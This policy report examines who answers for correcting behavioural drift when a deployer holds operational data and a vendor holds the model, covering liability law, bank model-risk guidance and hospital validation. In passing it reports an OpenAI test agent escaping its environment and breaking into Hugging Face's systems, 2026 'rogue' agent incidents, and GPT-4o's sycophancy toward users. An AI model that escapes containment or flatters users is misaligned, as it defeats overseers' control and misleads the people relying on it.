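# Who controls correction when the deployer holds the data and the vendor holds the model

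## What each side holds and what correction requires

Many organisations run AI models that they did not build. An insurer or a hospital might pay for access to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own, and use it for claims or patient letters. The vendor can change the model, often without asking the organisation. The organisation sees how the model affects real people's cases but usually cannot alter it. If the model's behaviour gets worse, correcting it takes both the organisation's information about those cases and the vendor's control of the model, so it is not obvious who should answer for the result.

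### The two parties and their assets

The vendor holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and decides how they change. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model on its own cases. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines close equivalents. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A provider may not be the vendor, however. An insurer that builds a claims tool around somebody else's model, and runs the tool under its own name, could be the provider of the tool while the model's developer is the provider of the model. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "vendor" only for the holder of the weights.

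The deployer holds the operational data, which includes the model's inputs and outputs, staff reviews, and what happened afterwards. The reviews and outcomes are the scarce part. A log of prompts and replies can show that the model denied a claim, but only a human review or a successful appeal can show that the denial was wrong.

A hypothetical insurer runs 10,000 claims a day through a vendor's model, and its staff review a random 200 of them. For months the model has wrongly denied 2.0% of all claims, or 200 a day. One day the share rises to 2.6%, or 260 claims.

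### Where drift comes from

That rise is a case of behavioural drift, which is a change over time in what a deployed system does on comparable cases or in how well its behaviour fits its task. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the unintended effects of a vendor updating weights, safety policies or infrastructure while the model's address stays the same. It lists effects such as lower accuracy and refusals of requests the model used to accept. The insurer needs the wider definition because the claims it receives can change as well as its model. Drift has four main sources.

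In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same but the vendor changes how it serves the model, for instance the infrastructure, the safety filters or the default settings. The term comes from Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, who had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. One model was still on offer under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the extra money they received had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. (Facchini builds a theory of "evidence anchoring" on such results, about how long an audit stays true.)

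A deployer can protect itself only partly by choosing its model name carefully. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) separates moving aliases such as "gpt-4o", which the vendor can point at newer models, from dated snapshots such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". A dated snapshot is a pinned version, meaning the vendor says the name will keep pointing to the same model, but that promise covers only the weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under the same pinned name. One component of the bias it measured had halved while a closely related one had not changed, a shift that a single overall score could have missed. The vendor did note in its documentation that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling could change, and described the effect as minor.

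Product drift is a change in which model a name stands for. It happens when the vendor replaces the model, redirects the name to another one, or retires the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Retirement is the more visible form of product drift. OpenAI has scheduled the original GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its successor. A successor is whatever a vendor offers in place of a model it retires.

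In data drift, the model stays the same but the cases change. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* gives the example of a local patient population that grows older than the one in the training data. It separately lists a related problem, concept drift, in which the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes, as when a new Covid variant arrives with different symptoms. For the insurer, a hailstorm that brings in thousands of unusual roof claims would be data drift. A court ruling that widens what the policy covers would be concept drift, because a denial that was correct before the ruling would be wrong after it, even though the model and the claim look the same.

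The last source is fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller, specific set of examples. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the model on last year's decisions so that its letters follow the company's format, but the model also learns the stricter standards applied that year. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, treats a deployer that fine-tunes a model as also being a developer, since the extra training can reduce or increase the original model's dangers.

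Deployers also change a system's behaviour in more ordinary ways. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points to edited prompts and updates to the documents a system looks up before it answers. These changes are easier to trace because the deployer's own change log ought to show them. But other causes can produce the same symptom. A move from 2.0% to 2.6% looks the same whether the vendor adjusted a filter or the weather changed, and two causes can act at once.

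### The four steps of correction

Correction means detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and checking the repair. Each step needs different assets.

Detection requires operational data, especially the data that has been reviewed. Tests before release are not enough on their own. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, note that such tests mostly run in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, they list the difficulty of detecting drift and a lack of information sharing among the obstacles to monitoring.

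The two sides need each other most for diagnosis. The deployer, such as an insurer, has the failing cases, and can sort them by type of claim and rerun them to see whether the fault repeats. The vendor has a record of what it changed and when, and can run the same cases on an older version or with a filter switched off. The insurer can tell from its own cases that water-damage claims are going wrong, but not why. Without those cases, the vendor has a list of recent changes but no reason to suspect any of them.

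What a repair requires depends on the cause of the fault. If the prompt is ambiguous, the deployer can quickly rewrite it. If a vendor's filter is catching medical words in injury claims, only the vendor can adjust it. Fixing a fault in the weights requires retraining, and therefore access to the weights. When a deployer cannot fix a fault, it will often work around it by adding an instruction to the prompt or sending a certain kind of claim to staff. That may be good enough, but the fault remains and can cause errors in cases the workaround does not cover.

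Checking the repair requires the repaired model and, again, operational data. OpenAI advises customers moving to a replacement model to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs before switching. The deployer has such requests, but the vendor may not. The vendor's own tests can show that a model has improved in general, but not that the repair works for the deployer's use. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), on the regulation of systems that infer what people think or feel, argues more generally that facts about the model and validation for a specific use answer different questions, and that neither can replace the other.

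So three of the four steps depend on data the deployer holds, and the other may depend on weights or settings the deployer cannot change. How much this split hinders correction depends on how the deployer gets its model.

### Five arrangements

The most common set-up is probably the vendor's API, an online connection through which the deployer's software sends requests to a model on the vendor's machines. The vendor may be able to see much of this traffic, at least for a while. OpenAI, by default, keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it, to enforce its usage policies. It does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. A customer can ask for zero data retention, which means the inputs and outputs are not stored, but OpenAI has to approve the request and some features are not covered. Even a vendor with full logs is mostly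 looking for misuse, and nothing in the logs shows that a denial was wrong.

A deployer can also rent the model from a third-party cloud company, which may then see the data too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, currently requires customers of its Bedrock service who want Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 to let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have people review them, unless the customer qualifies for an exemption. Anthropic makes this review a condition of access, but AWS does not share the content with Anthropic, the company that could change the model's weights.

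Fine-tuning on the vendor's platform gives the deployer some influence over the weights. The deployer supplies the examples and the vendor runs the training, which often produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights used with the unchanged base model. This influence depends on the vendor continuing to support the base model and offer training. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base models. It is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs.

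In an isolated installation, the model runs on machines with no connection back to the vendor. Google sells infrastructure for this, which customers host and manage on their own premises, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Anthropic described what such isolation does to a vendor in April 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) specifies that the statement concerned classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since the Pentagon's case rested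 on the fear that the company might interfere, but the claim matches what one would expect of a network the vendor cannot reach.

Finally, some developers publish their weights, and a deployer can run these on its own machines. The organisation that is accountable for the system then also decides when it changes. Facchini does not cover this arrangement, studying only systems whose model a third party trains, serves and retires.

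| Arrangement | Who sees the behaviour | Who can change prompts and filters | Who can change weights | Who can roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's API | Deployer. Vendor may hold temporary logs, without outcomes | Deployer: its own prompts and added filters. Vendor: built-in filters and defaults | Vendor | Deployer, to any older version the vendor still serves. Only the vendor can undo a serving change |
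| Third-party cloud | Deployer. Cloud company may hold temporary logs. On AWS, the vendor sees no content | Deployer: its own prompts and added filters. Cloud company and vendor: the rest | Vendor | Deployer, to any older version the cloud company still offers |
| Fine-tuned model on the vendor's platform | Deployer. Vendor may hold logs, and stores the training examples | As with the vendor's API | Deployer chooses the examples. Vendor runs the training and controls the base model | Deployer, to an earlier fine-tuned version, until the vendor retires its base model |
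| Isolated installation | Deployer | Deployer, as far as the product allows | Vendor makes new weights. Deployer decides whether to install them | Deployer, if it kept the earlier release and its licence permits |
| Open weights run by the deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, for as long as it keeps the files |

Rollback is more limited in the rented arrangements than the rollback column suggests. Microsoft keeps the previous major version of an OpenAI model available on its Azure cloud until that version's retirement date, so a customer can switch back only until then. If a customer tells Azure never to upgrade its model, Microsoft explains, the deployment stops working at retirement. *When the Model Retires* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software libraries, whose old versions a developer can keep indefinitely. Rolling back also does nothing about version drift, because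 the old weights run on the vendor's current infrastructure. Soto Valero (2026) writes in *Your Model Is a Dependency* that a customer can pin a model's name but not "the computation behind it".

### Control, accountability and liability

The table covers control, meaning the power to change the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts a role as having control only if its powers together give it an effective way to intervene. By that standard, an insurer that can only email the vendor's support desk does not control the weights, even if the desk replies quickly.

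Facchini and *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, both use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. For the insurer, the forum might be its regulator or a court. Facchini argues that the idea rests on a hidden assumption that whoever explains the system also decides when it changes. This is false for a rented model. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that the same separation affects specialist AI firms whose products customers reach through another company's platform. Such a firm, it argues, can stay exposed by contract or reputation after practical control has moved to the platform.

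Liability is the duty to pay, which is separate from explaining what happened. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) sees liability as useful because it gives organisations a reason to prevent and repair harm. It affects the model only indirectly, through changes those organisations make to how they deploy it. Who is liable is often unsettled. The NHS warns hospitals and other adopters that nobody has established who is liable when healthcare technology causes harm, and that they should not assume the developer will carry all the liability.

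In the insurer's case, accountability, control and liability are separate. The insurer has to explain 260 wrongful denials to its regulator. It controls its prompt and review process but not the model's weights. Who pays for the harm depends on insurance law and the insurer's contract with the vendor.

### The day the rate rises

Suppose the insurer uses a pinned version of the model through the vendor's API, without fine-tuning. Only someone who knew the right answer for all 10,000 claims could see that the rate of wrongful denials is now 2.6%, and the insurer knows it for only 200. Its reviewers can expect to find four wrongful denials a day at the old rate and about five at the new one. Chance typically moves the count by about two in either direction, so they would find five or more on roughly 37% of days at the old rate, and four or fewer on about 40% of days at the new rate. The insurer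 therefore learns almost nothing from one day's reviews about whether the rate has changed, and about 255 of the 260 people wrongfully denied are outside the sample.

The insurer sees all 10,000 decisions, so it might notice that total denials are up by 60. But that doesn't necessarily mean more denials were wrongful, because more people may have sent in claims that the policy does not cover.

The vendor, unlike the insurer, knows whether it changed a filter or a default setting the night before. It may also have the text of the day's claims, unless the insurer has zero data retention. Either way, it does not know which denials were wrong. Sixty extra mistakes at one customer are unlikely to stand out in its overall traffic, so the vendor will probably not learn of them unless somebody complains.

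The insurer could act that same day if it suspected a problem. It could review more claims, rewrite the prompt, or move to another version that the vendor still serves. It could also stop all automatic denials and have staff decide those claims, which would contain the harm even if nobody knew the cause but would take a lot of staff time. Only the vendor can retrain the model or undo a change to its filters, and changing shared filters also affects other customers, for whom the current setting may work better.

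If the insurer reports a problem, it has about five bad cases to send. Four would probably have occurred without any drift, and the files don't show which one the drift caused. If the vendor's repair brings the rate back to 2.0%, the insurer's 200 daily reviews will take as long to reveal the improvement as they took to reveal the fault.

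## The case for holding the vendor accountable

If the insurer's extra denials come from the model's weights or the vendor's filters, the insurer can contain the damage but cannot remove the cause. People who want to hold the vendor accountable argue that a duty to repair does little good if it falls on a party that can't make the repair. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's summary of a bill it drafted, complains that AI developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms with little ability to test or fix the model.

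Central repair can also save a lot of duplicated work. If a thousand deployers rent the same faulty model, the vendor can repair it once for all of them, instead of each deployer having to find and test its own workaround.

Liability would also give the vendor a reason to look for faults. A vendor that loses nothing when a customer's claimants are wrongly denied has little financial reason to search for such errors, except to keep the customer. Vendors can miss even dramatic failures. DeBardeleben recounts that in July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI did not need a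 customer's records to find this out, because the agent was its own.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this kind of argument its best-known form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, pay for it whether or not that party is to blame. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm itself.

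Suppose the insurer's 60 extra wrongful denials a day come from a vendor's filter that reacts to medical words in injury claims. If each denial does $1,000 of harm, the drift costs $60,000 a day. The insurer could send all 500 of its daily injury claims to staff at $40 each, which would cost $20,000 a day for as long as the fault lasted. The vendor could adjust and retest the filter for, say, $100,000, which would be cheaper than the workaround after five days. Twenty deployers using the same workaround would spend $400,000 a day between them, while the vendor would still need to make only one repair.

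The result can reverse when the denials are wrong for a different reason. If a court widened what the policy covers, the insurer could rewrite its prompt in an afternoon, while the vendor would have to keep track of insurance law everywhere it has customers.

These calculations assume that somebody knows what caused the rise, but nobody does on the day it happens. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more practical test in 1972. A court should ask which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. The insurer knows more about the harm and the vendor can do more about it, so even this test doesn't clearly pick one of them. But liability might lead the vendor to learn more about the harm, because a vendor that has to pay for wrongful denials has a reason to ask its customers for reviewed cases, and perhaps to pay for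 them.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had to make a hurried central repair to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because an update had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of this sycophancy, including cases where ChatGPT supported outright delusions.

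OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the launch.

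The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. The fix required no repairs by ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

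This was an easy case, though, because OpenAI both made the model and ran the product, so it had the weights and the users' reactions. Flattery is also much easier to notice than a rise in wrongful denials from 2.0% to 2.6%. More user data might not have helped, because the ratings contributed to the problem by recording what people liked, which was sometimes bad for them. A vendor that treated an insurer's silence as approval could make a similar mistake.

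The rollback is better evidence for the argument about incentives. OpenAI's own testers warned it, but it overrode them because the other results were positive. It later called that decision wrong. If OpenAI had expected to pay for any harm, it might have given the testers' doubts more weight.

### What a vendor can do after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for vendors that discover a danger in a model they have released. A vendor could block particular users, limit how much each user can request, filter or remove some of the model's abilities, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The plan has four stages, adapted from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, carry out the correction, then recover and learn from the incident. In one example, a fictional company discovers that agents running on its model are being used to destabilise a small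 country. The company cuts the number of prompts each customer can send per hour, but exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

The plan was for catastrophes, and its five options only restrict a model, leaving repair to the last stage. An insurer that suddenly lost the right to use the model for claims might be harmed more by the correction than by the drift. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this and recommended that vendors agree on such measures with customers by contract and arrange fallback options. They also told vendors to keep control of access to their models, since these restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model is open.

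A vendor has since used the bluntest of the five options. In 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DeBardeleben notes that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. Customers lost access even though nobody had found a fault in how the models served them.

More recent proposals would leave less to the vendor's judgement. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026) reported that in October the White House went further for one kind of failure, ordering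 leading AI companies to disclose any known incidents of "rogue" agents and to help the affected organisations repair the damage.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has written part of the case for vendor accountability into law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a company builds a model into its own product and the model makes that product defective, the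 vendor can be liable as the maker of a component, alongside the company.

Liability depends partly on the "manufacturer's control", which can continue long after a sale. A manufacturer has control over a change if it makes the change, or authorises or consents to somebody else making it. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through a third party. A vendor that serves a model through an API would normally meet this definition for as long as the service runs.

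A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A vendor could therefore be liable for introducing a dangerous fault after release or for leaving one unrepaired.

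However, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Product safety rules may set the threshold for such a modification. If they do not, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A hospital that downloaded a model for writing letters and retrained it to rank emergency patients could take on this liability.

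However, the directive covers only some losses. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use only for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, and purely financial loss does not count. So neither the insurer nor a homeowner whose roof claim the model wrongly denied could use the directive to recover their losses from the vendor. A patient might have a case if a wrongful denial delayed treatment and the delay caused an injury, but would still have to link that injury to a defect in the product.

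According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must pass national versions of the rules by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National law also decides how courts calculate compensation and whether it covers non-material harm such as pain and suffering.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, one of several members of the European Parliament calling for new liability rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly answered concerns about autonomous agents by saying that the EU AI Act is enough.

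### The strict-liability debate

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who is strictly liable in many places.

Strict liability for products grew out of an earlier form of the vendor's information advantage. Justice Roger Traynor, quoted in Lawfare, observed that the public could no longer understand or inspect how factories made their goods. The Future of Life Institute similarly argues that a victim of AI harm cannot easily prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's lab. Drift adds another reason for strict liability, because nobody has settled how closely a careful vendor should monitor its customers' results. A vendor accused of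 negligence might therefore be able to say that it did not know about the fault and had no duty to look. Under strict liability, it would owe damages whether or not it knew about the fault.

The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 brought strict liability for AI developers into mainstream politics. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt it (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Porcaro had argued in July for treating advanced AI like other "ultrahazardous" activities, whose risks remain even when people take care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. In November, Desai argued in *‘Strict liability’* that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI.

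Some politicians want AI companies to pay for harm but don't support strict liability, which doesn't require fault. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, said the people who make a harmful AI product should be responsible, but the bill he described would make AI firms liable only for reckless design and users only for reckless deployment. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). President Trump and many Republicans oppose heavier regulation because they worry about falling behind China.

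Even the strictest proposals might do little for the insurer's claimants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make the largest developers strictly liable and exempt independent deployers from liability under the act. It would also cancel contract terms that make other companies cover a developer's liability. But it applies only to catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, major disruption to critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Sixty extra wrongful denials a day, at $1,000 each, would cause about $22 million of harm a year, none of it property damage.

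Product liability bills come closer to covering ordinary drift. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss the case against them if the developer was available and solvent.

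Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts probably would not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they saw AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

### Objections and replies

A vendor cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The same model might write poems for one customer and deny claims for another, and the vendor has a limited view of both. This is a good reason not to hold the vendor responsible for every wrongful denial. It is a much weaker defence when the vendor caused the fault by changing its own filter. The vendor may not know which customers a change will hurt, but it can foresee that some use the model for important decisions, and it can test the change and warn them first.

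Vendors might respond to liability by banning the use of their models for insurance decisions, or by charging far more for it. Calabresi would reply that a product's price should reflect the harm it does, and that uses that cost more than they are worth should disappear. But if a vendor can't tell careful insurers from careless ones, it will charge them all the same price, and the careful ones will subsidise the rest. To set fairer prices, it would need to know how each insurer reviews its decisions, which many deployers would rather keep private.

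Kahn suggests that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' markets. If a vendor has to pay for an insurer's mistakes anyway, it may prefer to process the claims itself, keep the profit and control the whole system. The vendor would then hold both the data and the weights, which might make correction easier. But this would also reduce competition and increase dependence on a few vendors.

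Developers might also stop publishing their weights. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would make them liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving a published model, or any model derived from it, for five years after release, even though they cannot recall the copies. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that giving something useful to the public does not excuse a lack of due care. The EU is more lenient and exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

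Choi's point justifies expecting the developer to take care before release, when it can still test the model or decide not to publish it. But the developer cannot repair the copies after release. If the insurer runs published weights on its own machines, it is the insurer that can retrain them, so a rule that assigns the duty to whoever can make the repair would assign it to the insurer.

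## The case for holding the deployer accountable

A vendor can repair a fault for all its customers at once, but somebody has to notice the fault first, and the harm continues until the repair arrives or somebody stops using the model. The deployer is usually better placed than the vendor to notice the fault and stop using the model. It also chose to use the model for that job.

The hypothetical insurer decided to have a model deny claims without a person checking each one. It could have used the model to draft recommendations for its staff instead, and the same errors would probably have done less harm. The insurer wrote the policies, so it knows what counts as a wrongful denial, and it finds out when a claimant wins an appeal.

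The insurer can also stop automatic denials before anyone knows what is causing the errors, which may be the best argument for holding the deployer accountable. An insurer that has to answer for its denials whatever the cause has a reason to act at once, whereas everyone can wait for the diagnosis if only the party that caused the fault has to answer for it.

The insurer also keeps the money it saves by automating. If the vendor had to pay for every wrongful denial, the insurer would have much less reason to spend those savings on daily reviews. Claimants have a contract with the insurer and may not know which vendor's model it uses.

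The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on operators, the parties that deploy algorithms, because operators make the most important decisions about how those algorithms affect society. NTIA agreed that the context of deployment matters, but concluded that both developers and deployers should be held accountable.

### What supervisors expect of banks

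US bank supervisors applied much of this argument long before language models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

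The supervisors applied the same principles to a vendor's model as to one the bank had built itself. According to the text the FDIC (2024) keeps online, a bank should ask the vendor for test results and an account of the model's design and limitations, then validate its own use of the model. Because the vendor may not reveal the code, the bank may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the outputs move) and benchmarking (comparing the model with another one). It should also compare the model's outputs with what happened to its own customers.

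The insurer could do almost all of this without access to the weights. It could resubmit a denied injury claim with the medical words replaced by plainer ones. If the claim was then approved, and the same happened with similar claims, the insurer would have good evidence that the medical words were triggering the fault. It still could not tell whether the cause was a filter or the weights, but this evidence would be much more useful to the vendor than five bad cases.

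SR 11-7 also covered models after launch. Banks were to track overrides, cases where staff reject the model's output, because a high rate often means the model needs revision. When somebody adjusted a model, the bank was to test the old and new versions against real outcomes. The staff who controlled model risk needed the authority to restrict a model's use, and the bank needed a contingency plan in case the vendor's model became unavailable.

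The three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still holds each bank ultimately responsible for managing its own model risk. Sound practice still includes validating a vendor's model and monitoring its results, and an outside firm can do the validation. The guidance no longer advises banks to have a contingency plan for losing a vendor's model. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. But they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of the law.

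The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can take actions with some independence. The agencies called these technologies novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads loan applications.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", in line with a recent executive order. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can initiate transactions could need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes measures that would help with drift. A bank may reassess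 a use after a material change, adapt its validation to a vendor's continuously updated model, and test how it would suspend the system and carry on without it. However, the firm notes that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published questions about AI in September that state examiners may use.

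Banking shows that supervisors can hold a deployer accountable for a model it cannot inspect. It is weaker evidence that this would work for the insurer. A bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Similarly, the insurer doesn't learn whether a denial was wrong unless someone appeals or reviews it.

### Hospitals and the Epic sepsis model

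A well-known example of a deployer testing a vendor's model comes from health care. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

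The researchers measured the model's area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 at Michigan.

At the alert threshold the study examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, but only about one in eight involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so its alerts would rarely have given doctors information they had not already acted on.

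Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, which the researchers had not done. That is a fair point about setup, but it also means a hospital could not safely rely on the vendor's accuracy figures. In October 2022, Casey Ross reported in *STAT* that Epic was overhauling the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, which show that a doctor already suspects an infection. It also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

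Michigan's researchers found the problem using only the model's scores and the hospital's records. They measured how well the model fitted one health system, not changes over time, but a hospital could repeat the comparison every few months to look for drift. Repairing the model for everyone still depended on Epic, and news of the overhaul came about 16 months after the study.

Few hospitals have the research staff of a university. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 national survey of US hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 82% had tested at least some of them for accuracy on their own data, 74% had tested at least some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after introducing them. For all or most of their models, the shares were 71%, 57% and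 58% respectively.

These figures may make the hospitals look better than they are. About half of those invited responded, usually through their chief information officer, and the survey did not establish how good the tests were. Many respondents did not know what their hospital had done, including 18% when asked about monitoring after introduction.

Averages also hide large differences between hospitals. The table gives the 2024 shares by type of hospital, apparently counting only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models.

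| Hospitals using predictive models | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
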